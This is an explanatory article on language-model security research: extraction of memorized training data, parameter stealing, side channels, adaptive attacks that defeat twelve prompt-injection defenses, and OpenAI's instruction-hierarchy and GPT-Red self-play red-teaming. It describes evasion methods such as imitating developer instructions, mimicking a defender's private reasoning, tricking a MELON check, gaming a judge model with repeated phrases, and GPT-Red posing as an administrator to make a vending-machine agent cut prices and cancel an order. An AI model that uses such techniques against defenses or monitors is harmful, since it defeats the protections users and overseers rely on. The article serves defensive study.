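This was one of the most successful cases. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books in the study recovered 10 percent or less, although Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*. The models were run with different settings, so the table is not a ranking of how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the team recovered more by restarting at each chapter and retrying after refusals. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models were trained, and every model failed at the first step.

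Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on September 9, 2025. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, and these figures may not apply to them.

Researchers disagree about how much additional training data fine-tuning can recover. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Fine-tuning on only Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

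Meta has released both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-405B, so the researchers could also measure memorization before and after alignment, which outsiders could not do with ChatGPT. The base version scored as high as 92 percent on their measure of how much of a book a model reproduces. The instruction-tuned version scored between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning it on Murakami's writing raised the scores to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

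In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the measure is invalid. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 outputs for each excerpt of a book and counted a word as reproduced if it fell in any matching run of five or more words. A run that short can easily be a coincidence, and the field's usual minimum is about 37 words. The summaries also supplied names, events and sometimes phrases from the book, which a capable model could reassemble. Liu and colleagues removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but this misses words the model has rearranged. Cooper points to Liu and colleagues' comparison test, in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on synthetic stories and still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although they had described extraction in that test as close to zero.

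The breakdown by length in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* supports much of this criticism. When the researchers tested models on authors outside the fine-tuning data, 76.6 percent of the words they counted came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent from runs of 50 or more. For a few books, however, the long runs alone cover a substantial share of the text, including 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output. The base Llama model also produced a run of 2,680 words, which neither chance nor a summary could explain.

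The headline percentages are unreliable, but the conclusion that alignment leaves memorized text in place does not depend on them. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can expose earlier memorization and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning the leading models could expose huge amounts of it.

### Other kinds of leaks

Nasr has also helped to show that deployed systems leak images as well as text from their training sets. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), he and his colleagues recovered training images from Stable Diffusion. They later put the number at about 100, out of several million, in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. When prompted with one person's name, the model generated a nearly identical copy of that person's photograph.

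*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that extracts some of a model's parameters. For less than $20 in queries, Carlini, Nasr and their coauthors recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. The attack used numerical information that the public interface revealed about possible next tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

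*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2024), by Nasr and his coauthors, describes four types of component in the software around a model that can leak private data. One is a filter that blocks verbatim training data. An attacker can observe what the filter blocks and work out secrets in the training set, such as cryptographic keys, even if the model never memorized them.

Nasr and Carlini's *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) describes an attacker who watches encrypted traffic and learns from its timing, as in Nasr's early work on Tor. Many systems save computing power by generating predictable text faster, so the delays between packets give clues about the content. On open-source systems, the attack could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90 percent precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, it could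 tell certain messages apart or identify the user's language.

### Advice to developers

Nasr and colleagues advise developers to test the base model for discoverable memorization before alignment training makes it harder to detect. Outsiders could not do this for ChatGPT, because OpenAI had not released its base model. Removing duplicate documents from the training data is not enough to prevent memorization. Two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, each produced about 1.3 million different memorized sequences, although the developers had removed duplicates from only one version's training data.

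*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* acknowledges that any base model trained on the internet can produce hate speech, and that alignment training exists to prevent it. Because a bad result from a base model does not prove that the finished product is unsafe, the paper recommends testing the base model, the aligned model and the complete system that customers use, with help from outside organizations.

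They also distinguish an exploit from the vulnerability that makes it possible. ChatGPT was vulnerable because it had memorized its training data and could be made to diverge, and the request to repeat a word exploited this. A company can block such requests by filtering them out or training the model to refuse them, but that leaves the vulnerability in place for other attacks.

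## Testing defenses against attackers who adapt

Replaying known attacks doesn't show whether a defense can stop new ones, so Nasr and his coauthors design attacks around the defense they are testing. Three of their earlier studies showed why this matters and how hard such attacks are to design for text.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr, Nasr and colleagues built a filter that stops a model from printing exact copies of its training data. The model still produced near copies, and users could get around the filter by asking for the text in a slightly different style. In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial examples on chatbots. The best existing methods for altering text mostly failed, even when the researchers knew that a successful attack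 existed. Altering images worked easily on models that accept them, so the text failures were due more to weak attacks than to strong models. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), Hayase, Nasr and three others improved the text attacks by querying the target model directly. Earlier attackers had usually developed a prompt on an open model and hoped it would also work on a closed one.

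### The argument from computer security

Computer security researchers assume that an attacker knows how a defense works and has plenty of computing power. In cryptography, a system counts as secure only if no attacker within a stated computing limit can break it. Nasr and colleagues argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defenses for language models should be tested against such attackers, and that most had not been.

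Nasr and colleagues traced the problem to earlier research on images. Algorithms that needed little computation were better than people at fooling image classifiers, so running an algorithm became the normal way to test a defense. Researchers kept doing this with language models, where the algorithms are much weaker. GCG, a well-known attack Nasr helped develop, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. People often do better by trial and error. Even so, most designers of defenses either replayed a fixed list of old attack prompts or ran a general-purpose algorithm with little computation. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier.

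As in a privacy audit, a successful attack proves that a defense is weak, but an attack may fail only because the attacker was weak.

### Four kinds of attacker

All the attacks in the study follow the same cycle. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The team carried out this cycle in four ways.

- **Gradients.** An attacker with access to the model's parameters calculates which changes of wording are likely to help. This is still unreliable for text, and the team used it against only one defense.
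- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training writes an attack, sees the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 such sessions for each test case and used the results to retrain the attacker. They also gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro writes variations on earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model rates them from 1 to 10. The attack stops after 800 queries.
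- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch an AI agent's reasoning and actions, then revise their attacks.

Nasr organized the project, worked on the reinforcement-learning attack and ran its experiments, according to the paper's list of contributions.

### How the twelve defenses failed

The defenses are of four types. Some add wording to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, some use a separate detector to screen what the model reads or writes, and some rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

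Most prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office work, such as sending email, and comes across planted instructions. The table gives the best result of an automated attack. When a defense tested on AgentDojo protects a separate model, that model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 99% |
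| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 94% |
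| Model Armor | Detector | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request | 89% |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. The attacks that beat the trained models often imitated instructions from the developer. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the attacker presented the malicious action as a necessary step in that task.

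The search attack got past MELON more often when it had a description of the defense. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted instructions, and MELON blocks it. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without the description. When the researchers provided it, the attack learned to write instructions that didn't apply to summaries, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

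The results also depended heavily on the underlying model. AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a developer who used only those attacks would have concluded that the model needed no defense. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75 percent of the time. With a defense added, the rate ranged from 47 percent for Spotlighting to 81 percent for Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues wrote that the prompting defenses made models no more robust, but the drop from 75 to 47 percent with Spotlighting is an exception in their results. They expected a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too.

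### Objections to the tests

Nasr and colleagues said they were asking whether a defense works, regardless of the resources needed to break it. They argued that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of chips isn't secure in the way that encryption is, even if few real attackers have such resources. The search attack was allowed up to 800 queries, but when it succeeded, the median number was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defense.

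The researchers let the attacker see each detector's confidence score and whether the detector had flagged the text. Attackers of a commercial product might not see either. But the people in the competition had less feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors.

The success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers usually followed each defense's original test procedure, so the benchmarks and definitions of success differ. The study also doesn't show that every kind of defense fails, because the researchers left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material. Planted text can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. However, these systems can do only a limited range of tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next.

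Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that detectors are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated attacks, but some detectors also stop legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defense and 39 percent with PIGuard, the most resistant detector. PromptGuard lowered the completion rate by only two points but stopped very few attacks.

### People against automated search

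The researchers could compare people with the search attack in 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favored the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search attack had only one run at it. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

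Most individual attempts failed. When MELON was protecting GPT-5, for example, only 1 to 2.4 percent of submissions succeeded, depending on the model's reasoning setting. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a defense can block nearly every attempt and still always be broken eventually.

### The lessons the researchers drew

The first lesson in *The Attacker Moves Second* is that small, fixed tests are misleading. Designers often build a defense using known attacks and then test it on similar ones, but real attackers will try different attacks. The defenses with near-zero failure rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

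Automated attacks are a better test, but a defense that survives them may still be unsafe. Nasr and colleagues warned developers not to make beating these attacks the goal of their defenses. They consider an evaluation good if the testers try as hard as they can to break the defense and fail.

They also recommended continued human testing. Companies should tell their red-teamers about every defense in the system. Academics should spend time attacking their own defenses, since they know them best, and make it easy for others to attack them too.

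The last lesson is that the models researchers use to judge whether an attack has succeeded can be fooled. In the test of StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score was not evidence of how well the defense worked. The team checked all of its reported attacks by hand to rule out such errors.

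### Google's tests of Gemini

Nasr and eleven co-authors had already done a study of this kind at Google DeepMind. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Gemini resists malicious instructions in the data it reads for a user. Nasr and colleagues later cited the paper as an example of search attacks that use a language model to suggest new wording.

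Google still treats indirect prompt injection as unsolved. Adam Gavish of Google's generative AI security team wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

### Training OpenAI's models to rank instructions

At OpenAI, Nasr has worked on training models to resist these attacks. He co-wrote *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to follow an "instruction hierarchy". Instructions from the system's operator come first, then those from the application's developer, then the user's, and finally any in the output of a tool such as a web search.

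The rule has a simple mathematical form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses allowed by the instructions at level i, starting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower-level instruction if it is compatible with all higher-level instructions and otherwise ignores it. Suppose the operator forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it in French. No response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request.

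The training tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word, so that a short program can check the answer. For each task, an attacker model writes a conflicting instruction and revises it after seeing how the model being trained responds. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, to discourage the model from refusing everything. Without those tasks, the model's average helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

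Guo and colleagues used this method to train GPT-5 Mini and then paid 127 people to attack it. Each task carried a bounty, usually $510, which the successful attackers shared. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. Adding a second model to monitor its answers reduced the attackers' success rate further, from 11.7 to 7.1 percent. The trained model's ordinary chat responses did slightly worse in comparisons.

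The researchers also froze the newly trained GPT-5 Mini and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first but kept improving with training. The monitor slowed the attacker's progress considerably, although it had seemed to help this model little in fixed tests. Fixed tests can therefore underrate a defense as well as overrate it.

### GPT-Red

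In *IH-Challenge*, either the attacker or the defender trained while the other stayed fixed. GPT-Red, which Nasr also worked on, trains both at once, a method known as self-play. The attacker is rewarded for making a defender misbehave, and the defender is rewarded for resisting and finishing its original task. Each has to find new strategies as the other improves.

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power on it as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models. In a typical indirect attack, GPT-Red can alter one piece of material that the defender will read, such as a search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on one narrow strategy, so the team trained GPT-Red against many defenders. It learned,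 for example, to write text that resembles the defender's private reasoning, which the defender treats as its own.

The researchers compared GPT-Red with people in a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection contest, using scenarios unlike those GPT-Red was trained on. According to OpenAI's July 2026 post on GPT-Red, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13 percent. This apparent reversal of the 2025 result, in which people beat automated search, may partly reflect how success was measured. The earlier study counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, whereas the GPT-Red paper describes its comparison in terms of average success rates. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

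GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory. After practicing on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. By posing as an administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

### Does GPT-5.6 meet the 2025 standard?

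GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model that OpenAI hardened with GPT-Red, failed against only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come from the user. That result alone doesn't meet the standard in *The Attacker Moves Second*, because the model had trained on attacks from GPT-Red.

OpenAI did try to separate training from testing. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and all agentic coding, out of its robustness training. The model resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests, a more informative result than 0.05 percent. It resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 contest, but nobody had adapted those attacks to GPT-5.6.

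GPT-Red can adapt its attacks to a new model by trying drafts on it, so this is a much harder test than replaying old prompts. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The *IH-Challenge* experiment suggests a stronger test, which is to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it. According to the 2025 lessons, human attackers should also test the model, with full knowledge of its defenses and time to revise their attacks.

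Indirect injections remained more successful than direct ones. They worked against Sol 3.77 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards that its products add to the model, so the rate for a real attacker should be lower.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better. It resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 percent, and 99.99 percent of direct ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had continued to train its models against an automated attacker, and these tests again came from GPT-Red, so the same reservation applies.

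These are also averages per attempt. If every attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 800 attempts, the limit for the search attack in 2025, would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0021)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81.

The true figure for a typical task is probably lower, because a model's failures tend to cluster in a few difficult cases. For jailbreaks, OpenAI already reports a stricter measure, in which Astra passes only if it resists all of a given number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this measure, against attackers that OpenAI had not used to train it.

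OpenAI produced most of these results itself, though it also tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection with Gray Swan, an outside company that builds automated attacks. TechRepublic called for independent testing of GPT-5.6 and advised companies to limit the damage a successful injection can do. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and a person should approve any payment, export of data or destructive action.
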